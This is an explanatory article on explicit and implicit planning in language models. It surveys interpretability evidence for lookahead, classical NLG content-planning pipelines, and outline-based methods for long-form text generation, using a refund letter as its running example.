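# Explicit sentence and paragraph plans in language models

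## What an explicit plan is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An explicit plan is a separate representation of what a stretch of text will say, produced by the system before it writes that text. It may be a written outline, a number from a fixed list, or a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The part of the system that produces the plan is the planner, and the part that turns the plan into words is the realizer, though a single network can do both jobs in turn. People build these systems hoping that settling the content first will make long text more coherent, and that the plan will give them something to inspect or edit before the text is written.

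A letter about a late delivery might have three paragraphs. The first gives the facts, the second asks for a refund, and the third names a date for the reply. Before the word "refund" appears, something in the system has to make it likely, and designs differ in where they store the plan to ask for a refund.

### How an ordinary model writes

Standard models work by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens which really came next in its training text get high probability. For a text x of T tokens after a context c (the customer's instructions, say), the model's probability is a product of single steps:

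$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position t. No factor in the product stands for a paragraph. When the first paragraph of the letter ends, the model's output is a distribution over the next token, and that is all it is.

The usual score for this kind of prediction is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on text the model did not train on. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but the score averages over single tokens, so a model can improve it considerably without getting better at ordering the contents of a letter.

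Between input and output, the model computes hidden states. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, write $h_{\ell,i}$ for the hidden state after layer ℓ at token position i, which is a vector of d numbers. Attention moves information between positions, so later positions can use the hidden states of earlier ones. A hidden state at the end of the first paragraph could therefore carry information about the refund long before the refund appears in the output.

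Several other tools recur in planning designs. An embedding is a vector that represents a token, sentence or longer passage, usually arranged so that passages with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Current text embeddings can contain about 3,000 numbers. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a vector, often much smaller than the input, and the decoder reconstructs the input from that vector. Vector quantization replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entry in a finite list of learned vectors, called a codebook, so the entry's index is enough to identify it. A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state as a few active features from a very large dictionary. People can often name these features (for example, "rhymes with -it"), so researchers use sparse autoencoders, and closely related models called transcoders, to look for plans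 inside models that have no planner.

### Plans that nobody built in

Researchers have found implicit plans in language models. An implicit plan is information about later text that sits in ordinary hidden states, with no unit set aside for it. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme also changed. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended in the injected word.

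This causal evidence is narrow. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined, which may mean that their tools missed some or that the model does not always plan. They describe their examples as success cases, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets out a test for planning that can be applied to other models. To count as planning, a feature must point to a future token, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the output. Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B failed the test on the same couplet. It produced a rhyme ("habit"), but the features for that word mattered only at the last step, so it had improvised.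 On 60 programming tasks that the model solves correctly, the test labelled 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. The plans were for single tokens, such as the "1" that sets which column a sorting function uses.

Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call it universal. They tested 23 open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, by adding a vector to the hidden state of one token at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But in most of these models the intervention worked well only when applied to the first line's rhyme word, where it may simply change what later steps retrieve from that position. Ma and Rui swapped hidden states between couplets with different rhymes and found a similar difference between models. Swapping at the line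 break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, even though the upcoming rhyme could be decoded from the hidden state at the line break in all three.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced how Alibaba's Qwen-3 models look back to the previous line for a rhyme. Features that mark the approach of a line's end direct attention to the end of the previous line, and the model gets the rhyme from there late in the line. A model that works this way needs no stored plan for the line. Hanna and Ameisen did find planning in Qwen-3 at very short range. Before naming the person who handles financial records, the 14-billion-parameter model has "accountant" features active, and these push it to write "an" rather than "a". Planning several tokens ahead was rare even at that size. Their result on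 couplets is in tension with that of Maar and colleagues, since the lines Qwen-3 wrote under steering did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

Most of the evidence that models plan content at the scale of sentences, rather than a single rhyming word, comes from probes, small predictors that take a hidden state as input. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states of the prompt alone. The probes predicted the length of the coming response, the number of reasoning steps and which animal a story would feature. Dong and colleagues interpreted this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment, then replaced the hidden states in every layer at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The animal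 could be decoded from the prompt's hidden states, but the story mostly did not depend on that information, or at least not on the hidden states at that one position.

The study closest to paragraph scale is *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026). They had four open models write 2,000 stories, split the stories into events, and labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Probes on the hidden states at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. But predictors given only the text so far did about as well, except on the very next event, so much of the apparent foresight may be information that any reader of the story also has. They also changed the share of social events in one model's stories by pushing its hidden states along a probe's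 direction, but this worked only at high strengths and reduced the stories' quality somewhat. The same method did not give comparable control over a second model.

Other measurements found mostly short planning horizons. On general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models during chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. When the task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, probes of the hidden states predicted the answer at close to chance until the model had counted the last digit. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the horizon depends on the task, being short for text generated from a formal grammar and longer for finding a path.

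Ordinary models do hold implicit plans, and the plans with good causal support concern a word or a rhyme a short way ahead. None of these experiments isolated a hidden state that represents what a later paragraph will say, such as "the second paragraph asks for a refund", and causes the model to write it. The experiments also didn't cover a frontier model of 2026. Larger models may well plan further ahead, since several of the experiments found that the signal grew with model size.

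### The plan as a separate variable

Maar and colleagues draw the line between implicit and explicit at the output: a plan is explicit if the model prints it. That is too strict for many recent designs, in which a network computes a vector in a slot of its own and hands it to a decoder without printing anything. What such designs share with a written outline is that the plan is a variable one can point to. Call it z. With c for the context and x for the text, as before, the probability of the text becomes

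$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid z, c)$$

The planner gives p(z | c), the probability of each plan given the context. The realizer gives p(x | z, c), the probability of each text given the plan and the context. Different plans can lead to the same text, so the probability of a text given the context is the product of these two terms summed over every possible plan. If the plan is a continuous vector, the sum becomes an integral. In practice, a system seldom computes the sum and instead samples one plan and writes from it.

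The formula is an identity of probability theory and holds for any variable z, so it does not show that the plan affects the text. If the realizer does not use z, then p(x | z, c) equals p(x | c) for every plan, and the formula still holds.

A bottleneck rules this out by taking the context away from the realizer:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid z)$$

Now everything in the letter that depends on the customer's instructions must have passed through the plan. Any other route by which information reaches the text is a bypass. The most obvious one is the c in p(x | z, c). A less obvious one can occur when a system plans paragraph by paragraph. If the realizer takes the finished first paragraph as input while it writes the second, it can use the complaint there to predict that a refund request comes next, whatever the plan for the second paragraph contains.

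The difference matters when the plan is changed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the planner has two plans for the second paragraph, "refund" and "apology", and picks "refund" with probability 0.9. A bottleneck realizer writes a refund request with probability 0.95 under the first plan and 0.05 under the second, so the letter contains one with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Another realizer receives the instructions, doesn't use the plan, and writes a refund request with probability 0.86 under either plan. The two systems can't be told apart from their letters alone. But if the plan is fixed at "apology", the probability of a refund request falls to 0.05 in the bottleneck system and stays at 0.86 in the other.

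If the realizer sees only the plan, the plan must carry all the information specific to the text. A single entry from a codebook of 512 carries at most 9 bits (2^9 = 512), while a five-digit order number alone needs about 17. A realizer given only that entry could write a generic refund request, but it couldn't reliably include a particular customer's order number. Many designs therefore give the realizer the context as well, even though the plan may then have little effect on the output.

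The letter's second paragraph could have its intention stored in any of these forms:

- **Outline:** "2. Ask for a full refund of the purchase price."
- **Code:** entry 212 of a 512-entry codebook, which in training came to stand for paragraphs that ask for money back.
- **Vector:** 1,024 numbers beginning 0.12, −0.87, 0.05, which a decoder turns into a request for a refund (some models predict a vector of this kind for each sentence).

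Anyone can read the outline and change "full" to "partial". The code is easy to swap for another, but readers have to infer its meaning from the paragraphs that share it. The vector can hold far more detail than either, but its individual numbers may not mean anything to a person.

Each of these designs can be tested in four ways. The first test is whether the plan makes the letter more coherent than one from an ordinary model of the same size. The second is whether the realizer follows the plan, so that changing "refund" to "replacement" in the plan changes what the second paragraph asks for. The third is what leaks, meaning what wording or facts the plan carries beyond its stated meaning and the realizer uses. The fourth is whether a person can read the plan before the letter exists and learn what the letter will ask for.

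## Content planning and realization in classical text generation

Programs that plan a text before wording it are much older than neural language models. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in natural language generation, which studies how to turn data into readable text, wrote programs that stored the plan in a separate data structure. *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* gives business letters and weather reports as typical uses.

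*Building applied natural language generation systems* (Reiter and Dale, 1997) describes the standard way to build a text generation system. Content planning chooses which facts to state and puts them in order. Sentence planning groups the facts into sentences, chooses words for them, and decides how to refer to each thing (by name, description or pronoun). Surface realization applies the grammar. The three parts run as a pipeline, each working on the output of the one before. *Reference Architecture for NLG Systems* calls this Reiter and Dale's "consensus" architecture.

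### One set of facts through the pipeline

Suppose the customer with the late delivery has a record of the order with five facts: the item (a desk lamp), the due date (3 March), the arrival date (17 March), the price (£40) and the warehouse (Leeds). A pipeline could write the first paragraph of the letter like this:

| Stage | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content planning | Leave out the warehouse, keep the price for the refund paragraph, put the other facts in order of time | item → due date → arrival date |
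| Sentence planning | Give the item its own sentence, join the two dates with "but", choose verbs and references | CUSTOMER order[past] ITEM. ITEM be[past] due 3 March but arrive[past] 17 March. CUSTOMER = "I"; ITEM = "a desk lamp", then "it" |
| Surface realization | Inflect the verbs, add prepositions and punctuation | "I ordered a desk lamp. It was due on 3 March but arrived on 17 March." |

The later stages have no access to the order record. This makes the pipeline a bottleneck in the sense of the previous section, so the word "Leeds" can't appear in the letter. If the letter gives a wrong date, someone can read the three stages' results in turn and find the stage that introduced it. But later stages can't repair a mistake. If the content planner drops the arrival date, the realizer will write a grammatical paragraph that doesn't mention the delay.

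### Schemas and rhetorical structure

Sorting by date is enough for a paragraph of three facts. Longer texts need some account of which facts belong together and why. Researchers developed two influential accounts in the 1980s.

McKeown (1982), in *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation*, used schemas, which are stored patterns for a paragraph. She studied how existing texts define and describe things and found that writers combine a small set of moves in fairly regular orders. Her program, TEXT, answered questions about the structure of a naval database. Its schema for definitions had five steps:

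1. Identify the thing as a member of a class.
2. Add any number of analogies, parts or attributes.
3. Give one or more examples or pieces of evidence.
4. Optionally, add an analogy, an attribute or some other elaboration.
5. Optionally, give another example or piece of evidence.

When asked "What is a ship?", TEXT first classed a ship as a water-going vehicle that travels on the surface. It skipped step 2. For step 3 it cited the database fields for displacement and draft as evidence that ships travel on the surface, and for step 4 it listed other fields, such as speed and fuel. It finished with the figures for one particular ship. When several facts fitted a step, the program picked the one most closely connected to the fact before it. A separate grammar component then turned the list of chosen facts into English.

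TEXT also chose between schemas. For a broad category such as guided projectiles, the database held more information about the subtypes (torpedoes and missiles) than about the category itself, so TEXT used a schema that describes a thing through its parts or kinds. It did this when the category was above a preset level in the database's hierarchy. McKeown could switch the program to another database without redefining the moves, but she noted that a different type of system, such as a tutor, would need new definitions.

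A schema fixes the order of the moves without representing what each is meant to do to the reader. Mann and Thompson (1986), in *Rhetorical Structure Theory*, built their plans from that purpose. Their theory describes a text as a tree of relations between passages. In most relations one passage, the nucleus, is the more essential, and the other, the satellite, supports it. They define each relation by conditions on the two passages and by the effect the writer wants. For the Evidence relation, the conditions are:

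- The reader may not yet believe the nucleus, which is the claim.
- The reader believes the satellite already or will find it credible.
- Understanding the satellite will make the reader more inclined to believe the claim.

The intended effect is that the reader believes the claim more strongly. In the letter, "the lamp came too late to be of use" could be a nucleus, with "it was a present for a birthday on 5 March" as its satellite.

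Mann and Thompson wanted a program that could build such a tree from a goal, without stored paragraph patterns. To get the shop to accept the claim about the lamp, the planner would first check whether the shop would believe the claim if the letter simply stated it. If not, the planner would look for evidence that the shop would believe and that supports the claim, then add an Evidence relation to the tree. It would apply the same checks to the new passage, so the tree would grow until the reader would accept every part.

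Nobody could program all of those checks. Mann and Thompson carried out the procedure by hand and answered about 30 kinds of question themselves, such as whether a reader will believe a statement. They reported that the procedure reliably produced structures that matched those of real texts or were acceptable for them, but they judged the results themselves, and people supplied the hardest knowledge. A planner working from the order record, for example, could never use the birthday as evidence, because the record doesn't contain it.

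### End-to-end models and the return of the plan

Designers of rule-based systems divided the work into stages partly because rules that went straight from data to text were too complex to write. Neural networks removed that obstacle. Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural data-to-text generation* that a single network can learn the whole mapping from enough pairs of data and finished text. Such end-to-end models need no schemas or hand-written grammar, and they produce fluent text. But the early ones often left facts out, repeated them or invented new ones, and several groups responded by reintroducing a separate planning step before a neural realizer.

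Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019), in *Step-by-Step*, separated planning from realization for WebNLG, a dataset that pairs short texts with sets of up to seven facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "John, employer, IBM". Their planner, which uses no neural network, lists every way to divide the facts into sentences, order them, and choose each fact's direction ("John works for IBM" or "IBM employs John"). Two facts allow 12 plans, and one example with five facts allowed 9,460. The planner ranks the plans by how common their choices are in the training texts. For instance, those texts reverse the relation "manager" 68% of the time, as in "is managed by". A neural translation model then turns the top-ranked plan into text, one sentence at a time.

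WebNLG contained no plans to train this model on, so Moryossef and colleagues recovered them by matching the names in each human-written text to those in possible plans. They found a match for 76% of the texts.

They compared the system with a strong end-to-end model on 440 facts, all from subject areas that appeared in training. The planned texts left out 6 facts and the end-to-end texts left out 41. The planned texts also expressed fewer facts incorrectly (17 against 39) and repeated or invented fewer (3 against 29). Moryossef marked the texts himself, without knowing which system had written each one. Crowdworkers rated the two systems about equally fluent. Every plan contains all the input facts by construction, so the realizer must have caused the six omissions.

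This reliability depended on small inputs, because the number of possible plans grows so fast that the program couldn't list them all for much larger sets of facts. The program also didn't use pronouns, because it wrote each sentence separately.

Castro Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the stages help when the pipeline and the end-to-end model use the same type of network. They built each one twice, once with a GRU (which reads its input one token at a time) and once with a transformer (the design behind current language models). Their pipeline ordered the facts, divided them into sentences, chose a wording with placeholders for names, filled in the names and pronouns, and then inflected the verbs. They also tested two earlier systems, a rule-based pipeline called UPF-FORGe and a neural model called Melbourne. Melbourne has no planning stage but, like their pipeline, writes placeholders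 first and fills in the names later.

The results below include BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a text's word sequences match human-written ones. Subject areas are "familiar" if they appeared in the training data and "new" otherwise. The last two columns come from a manual check of 75 inputs.

| System | BLEU, familiar | BLEU, new | Texts with all the facts | Texts with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
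| Pipeline, GRU | 55.75 | 38.55 | 67% | 1% |
| Pipeline, transformer | 56.35 | 38.92 | 68% | 8% |
| End-to-end, GRU | 57.20 | 6.25 | 47% | 41% |
| End-to-end, transformer | 50.79 | 5.88 | 39% | 53% |
| Melbourne | 54.52 | 33.27 | 73% | 19% |
| UPF-FORGe | 40.88 | 35.70 | 91% | 0% |

The end-to-end GRU had the highest BLEU score on familiar subjects, but both end-to-end models performed far worse on new ones. Given four facts about the songwriter Ace Wilder, the end-to-end transformer generated text about a test pilot born in Dallas, while the pipelines described Wilder as a songwriter born in Sweden and left out the other two facts.

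Melbourne's score of 33.27 suggests that planning was not the only cause of that gap. Much of the benefit on new subjects probably came from the placeholders, which meant the network did not have to produce names it had never seen. Melbourne's texts also contained all the facts slightly more often than those of the neural pipelines. The pipelines' clearest advantage was that they added fewer facts. They also had extra help from an expanded version of WebNLG, which supplied the correct intermediate result for each planning step during training. UPF-FORGe kept the most facts, but its designers had prepared it for every subject in the test.

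The same check shows that errors accumulate across the stages. In the GRU pipeline, 77% of the cases still had all their facts after the ordering step, 73% after the division into sentences and 67% in the finished text. The separate steps also performed poorly on new subjects. The GRU produced an acceptable order for 56% of inputs on familiar subjects but only 10% of those on new ones.

### Plans for whole paragraphs

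WebNLG texts are a single paragraph at most. Puduppully and Lapata (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, worked on reports of basketball and baseball games, which averaged 337 and 542 tokens respectively. Their macro plan is a sequence of paragraph plans. Each paragraph plan names the players, teams or parts of the game to cover and includes their full statistics. The realizer then selects which statistics to mention.

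For each game, a program first lists the candidate paragraph plans, which cover one player, team or event, or a combination of two. A neural planner then picks from this list, one paragraph at a time:

$$p(z \mid \mathcal{E}) = \prod_{k} p(z_k \mid z_{<k}, \mathcal{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the list of candidates and $z_k$ is the plan for paragraph k, so each choice depends on the paragraphs already planned. This is the planner term p(z | c) from the previous section, with the candidates as the context. Puduppully and Lapata trained a second network separately to write the report. It uses the most probable plan that a search finds and has no access to the game data outside that plan. To obtain plans for training, they matched the names and innings in human-written reports to the game tables and kept the order and the paragraph breaks.

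They also trained the text generator without a planner, on players and teams in a fixed order. In basketball, the data supported 97.6% of the stated facts with the planner and 81.3% without it. In baseball the difference was smaller, 94.4% against 92.7%. Planning brought the choice of facts closer to that of the human writers in both sports. It also brought the order of facts closer in basketball (17.7 against 12.1 on a similarity score out of 100), but the baseball scores were practically equal. In basketball, the version without a planner received only the four best players, so the differences there may not come from planning alone.

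People also compared the coherence of the reports on 20 games per sport. In baseball, the planned reports did about as well as human-written ones and clearly better than those of two neural models without macro plans. In basketball, they did not do significantly better than those of the other neural models, and they did clearly worse than the human-written ones. Nobody rated the version without a planner, so these ratings can't separate the effect of the plan from other differences between the systems.

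Even with a macro plan, the realizer sometimes used the wrong detail. One baseball report named the pitcher from the following play. A basketball report gave the Lakers' three-point shooting as 30 percent, the other team's figure, instead of 24. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) describes a later system that predicts each paragraph's plan together with the paragraph itself.

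### Why end-to-end models won

These planners all chose from a finite set of records, and someone had to prepare the records and define the form of a plan. Moryossef and colleagues expected that their method of constructing plans would need changes for other datasets. Puduppully and Lapata could recover plans from sports reports because those reports are full of names that also appear in the tables. There is no such table for an essay or for a letter based on a customer's loose instructions, so the planner has to come up with content as well as select it, which is the job of a written outline.

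Rule-based text also read badly. In the sports experiments, people rated a template system's reports the least coherent in both sports, although it stated facts with 99.9% precision. End-to-end models wrote better prose and needed only examples of input and output. Language models trained on general text then reduced the need for these examples, and they accept instructions on any subject. None of the three neural comparisons included a large pretrained language model, so the advantages they found for planning apply to the smaller end-to-end models of their time.

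Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, acknowledges that neural methods have overshadowed rule-based generation but still considers it the best way to build some applications.

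## Written outlines as plans

A language model can plan a refund letter by first writing an outline as ordinary text, then writing the letter with the outline in its context. Developers either train a model on texts that have plans attached or ask for an outline in the prompt.

### Where training plans come from

Collections of letters, stories and summaries rarely include the outlines that their writers used. Researchers therefore work backwards and derive a plan from each finished text. Suppose the second paragraph of the refund letter reads: "The lamp was a present for a birthday on 5 March, so it came too late to be of use. I would like a full refund of the £40 I paid." It could yield four kinds of plan:

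| Kind of plan | How to derive it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Take the most important word of each sentence | present → refund |
| Entity chain | List the names, dates and numbers in order | 5 March → £40 |
| Question-answer pairs | Write questions that the paragraph answers | When was the birthday? 5 March. What does the customer want? A full refund of £40. |
| Summary | Have another model summarize the paragraph | Explain why the lamp is no longer useful and ask for the money back. |

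The plan then goes in front of the text, with a marker between them, and the model trains on the joined sequence. With c for the instructions, z for the plan and x for the text, training minimizes

$$-\log p(z \mid c) - \log p(x \mid z, c)$$

The first term trains the model to predict the plan from the instructions, and the second trains it to write the text from the instructions and the plan. At inference, there is no finished text to derive a plan from, so the model writes its own plan and then continues with the text.

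The realizer has access to the instructions as well as the plan, so the plan is not a bottleneck. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) considered generating the text from the plan alone. They decided against it because a program had made their training plans and might have left out information that a realizer could not recover without other input.

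### Keywords, names and questions

The best-known systems trained this way date from 2019 to 2022. Their networks were far weaker than current models, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. But studies of these systems compared similar networks with and without planning, which later work often doesn't do.

In *Plan-and-Write*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2019) used keywords as plans. They extracted the highest-scoring word from each sentence of about 98,000 five-sentence stories, so the storyline for a story about a girl who crashes her sister's bike was "Carrie → bike → sneak → nervous → leg". One small network learned to write a storyline from a title, and a second learned to write the story from the title and storyline. A rule stopped the first network from using any word twice in a storyline.

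Crowdworkers compared pairs of stories for 300 titles. They preferred the planned stories to those of a similar network without a plan by 39.4% to 32.3% for coherence and by 38.5% to 16.3% for keeping to the title. For the title "The Virus", the unplanned story began with three sentences about Tim working on a project, while the planned story was about a repair company that finds a virus on the narrator's computer. Some of the planned stories' advantage may come from the rule against repeated words, since the unplanned network had no equivalent. The planned stories still had serious faults, such as a man with no money buying a pair of glasses.

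An entity chain is a more specific plan that lists the names, dates and numbers in a summary. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) put an entity chain before each training summary and trained a 568-million-parameter model, called FROST, to write both. With the plan, the names, dates and numbers in FROST's summaries matched those in human-written summaries more closely. The score for this match, out of 100, rose from 49.9 to 53.2 on multi-sentence news summaries and from 53.5 to 55.5 on one-sentence summaries. Overall similarity in wording improved much less.

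Planning did not stop FROST from inventing details. Many human-written summaries in its training data contain names that are missing from the article, and so do the plans derived from those summaries. Even on articles whose human-written summaries added no names or numbers, only 75% of the names and numbers in FROST's summaries came from the article, compared with 80% for the same kind of model without plans.

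The plan made unsupported names and numbers easier to remove. Narayan and colleagues had a program delete them from the plan before the model wrote the summary. On articles whose human summaries added no names or numbers, the share of the model summary's names and numbers found in the article rose to 94%, but human ratings of faithfulness barely changed (4.13 out of 5 before and 4.09 after). On articles whose human summaries did add some, the ratings rose from 3.31 to 3.53. The model could still add details that were not in the plan. One edited plan contained only two football clubs and a player's surname, but the summary said he had moved on a free transfer.

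An entity chain can't express a request or a reason. Question-answer pairs can, and Narayan and colleagues used them in their 2022 system, where they called the plan a blueprint. For each training summary, a program picked out names and noun phrases as possible answers, and a large model wrote a question for each. The program then filtered the pairs:

1. It answered each question from the summary and discarded those whose answer didn't match the original one.
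2. It split the summary into short claims and kept one question per claim, usually the one whose answer came last, because new information tends to come late in a clause.
3. It removed questions that overlapped with others and sorted the rest by where their answers appeared.

For a two-sentence summary about a car, this reduced 18 pairs to four. Narayan and colleagues then trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The first wrote the whole blueprint and then the summary. The second planned only the answers and produced the questions separately. The third planned and wrote one sentence at a time. Trained annotators saw three summaries at once and picked the best. The table shows how often each system won:

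| System | Answers from web pages | Wikipedia introductions | TV episode summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 49% | 35% | 42% |
| Whole blueprint first | 39% | 40% | 26% |
| Answers only | 39% | 37% | 39% |
| One sentence at a time | 30% | 28% | 44% |

The best planned system was not significantly better than the unplanned one on any dataset, and the sentence-by-sentence version was significantly worse on web answers. The unplanned model's summaries contained answers to at least as many of the reference questions on all three datasets, although Narayan and colleagues conclude that blueprints make text more informative. Planning did clearly improve accuracy. According to an automatic check, the source supported 64% of the sentence-by-sentence version's sentences on the Wikipedia task, compared with 56% without a plan, and 21% compared with 8% on TV episodes.

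Writing the plan and the text in one sequence worked much better than splitting them between two networks. When one network wrote the blueprint and another wrote the summary from that blueprint and the source documents, word overlap with the human-written answers on the web task fell from 59.0 to 46.3 out of 100. Narayan and colleagues attribute the drop to poor blueprints from the first network.

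Blueprints also make the output much longer. For TV episodes, adding the blueprint lengthened the average training output from 127 words to 598, but the model could write at most 512 tokens. The version that wrote the whole blueprint first sometimes left little room for the summary, which helps to explain its 26%. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) describes two later blueprint models, one of which copies its questions from the input instead of generating them.

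### Expanding an outline section by section

Once language models could follow instructions, a plan no longer needed its own training data. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, prompted GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. From a short premise the model wrote a setting, up to three characters and an outline of three points. For each point it then wrote four passages of 256 tokens. GPT-3 did not retain anything between calls, so a program built a new prompt for every passage from these parts:

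- the characters and other facts most relevant to the latest passage
- the outline points already covered
- a summary of recent events
- the current outline point
- the previous passage, word for word

The program generated several versions of each passage. Two smaller trained models ranked the versions by how well each continued the story and fitted the outline point. A final step corrected contradictions about the characters.

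Human raters compared these stories with ones that GPT-3 wrote directly, 256 tokens at a time. They judged 60% of the Re3 stories coherent in plot, against 46% of the direct ones, and 64% relevant to the premise, against 44%. But the systems differed in much more than the outline. The direct version had no summaries or ranking step, and its prompt held at most 768 tokens, so the start of the story dropped out as the text grew. The outline and summaries partly made up for a short context window, and models that can take in more than 100,000 tokens can fit a story of this length in full.

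Re3 stories often left out parts of their three-point outlines, so *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) made the outline more detailed and enforced it more strongly. The planner starts from a short outline and splits each point into two to five smaller events, then splits those again. For each new event, it generates several candidates and discards any that repeat events elsewhere in the outline. A model trained to spot events in the wrong order helps choose among the rest. The planner also gives every event a setting and a list of characters.

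To keep the text on the current event, DOC uses a small second model, called the controller. Yang and colleagues trained it on story passages paired with summaries that another model had written, the fourth kind of plan in the first table. It estimates the probability that the passage so far matches the event description. During writing, this estimate changes the score of each possible next token:

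$$\text{score}(x_t) = \log p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_{<t}) + \lambda \log q(\text{match} \mid z_k, x_{\le t})$$

Here $z_k$ is the current event, q is the controller's estimate, and λ sets how much weight the estimate gets. For each event, λ starts at 0 and rises step by step until the passage has covered the event. If λ is too low, the story wanders, and if it is too high, the text becomes narrow and repetitive. The controller's training examples included passages that begin on topic and then drift off it, because otherwise the controller would have given a high estimate to any passage with a relevant opening.

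Raters compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words from DOC and Re3. They judged a larger share of DOC's passages coherent in plot (by 22.5 percentage points) and faithful to the outline (by 28.2 points). Both systems used outlines, so this comparison is better evidence about the effects of detail and enforcement than the comparison with GPT-3 writing without a plan.

The refund letter is short enough to show the same procedure in full. The customer's instructions mention the late lamp, the birthday and the price. A model might first write the three main points and then split two of them:

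1. Say what happened.
   - The customer ordered a desk lamp that was due on 3 March.
   - It arrived on 17 March.
2. Ask for a full refund.
   - The lamp was a present for a birthday on 5 March.
   - The customer wants the £40 back and will return the lamp.
3. Ask for a reply by 31 March.

The model writes the first paragraph from point 1: "I ordered a desk lamp. It was due on 3 March but arrived on 17 March." For the second paragraph, the prompt contains the instructions, that first paragraph, the two parts of point 2, and point 3 as a preview. The model might then write: "The lamp was a present for a birthday on 5 March, so it came too late to be of use. I would like a full refund of the £40 I paid, and I will send the lamp back." The last paragraph needs only one sentence: "Please reply by 31 March."

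Previewing point 3 can lead the model to write it too soon. Yang and colleagues found in their work on DOC that this sometimes happened when they included later events in Re3's prompts. In the letter, the reply date would then appear in the second paragraph and perhaps again in the third. DOC could include the next event because its controller kept steering the text back to the current one, though this only partly solved the problem.

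### Generic outlines and repeated content

An outline can be correct but too general to give much guidance. For example, "1. Introduction. 2. Request. 3. Closing." fits almost any letter of complaint. A realizer given this outline and the instructions has little more information than one given only the instructions, so p(x | z, c) is close to p(x | c) and the important decisions are still made during writing. Yang and colleagues made this criticism of Re3's outlines, which were plausible but described the beginning, middle and end in one sentence each, leaving most of the plot to improvisation.

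Extra detail creates more chances for repetition. If the outline for the letter had "mention the delay" under all three points, the shop would read about 17 March three times. Each paragraph would follow its own part of the plan, so the repetition would be visible only in the outline as a whole. DOC filters out repeated events during planning. The sentence-by-sentence blueprint model was more prone to repetition because it planned each sentence without access to its earlier question-answer pairs. Annotators judged 31% of its pairs redundant on the Wikipedia task, compared with 5% for the version that wrote the whole blueprint first. On TV episodes, the figure was 82%, and it was 96% for blueprints that the program had derived from human-written summaries, so the model had learned from repetitive plans.

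Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, tested how closely the quality of an outline matches the quality of the finished text, since a close match would make it possible to predict the text's quality before generating it. Song ran seven writing methods on the same model, including four that use outlines, and had the model rate the outlines and the finished texts separately. The two rankings agreed only moderately, and no method was best at every length. SuperWriter, which plans a list of paragraphs with a fixed word count for each, ranked first on single chapters but not on whole books.

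This is weak evidence. The methods had to extract outlines from existing texts instead of planning new ones. The same model wrote and judged everything, only six samples went through the full writing stage, and Song left out parts of some methods, including SuperWriter's refinement step. But a moderate correlation is plausible, because the older systems' texts sometimes left out parts of the plan or added things that weren't in it.

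### Training models to write at length

Re3 and DOC needed a program to manage every passage. By 2024, models could read very long inputs but usually stopped writing after about 2,000 words. *LongWriter* (2024) traces this limit to the examples used to train models to follow instructions, which rarely contained longer outputs. Its remedy, AgentWrite, splits a long writing task into parts for existing models to complete. *LongWriter* used this method with GPT-4o to produce 6,000 long examples. Models trained on these and their usual data could write well-structured texts of more than 10,000 words.

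AgentWrite divides the text into parts while the training data is being made. *LongWriter* found that the main obstacle to writing at length was a lack of long training examples. If so, a model can learn to write long texts without a program that feeds it one outline point at a time. That removes one practical reason for using such a program, though a long text may still be incoherent.

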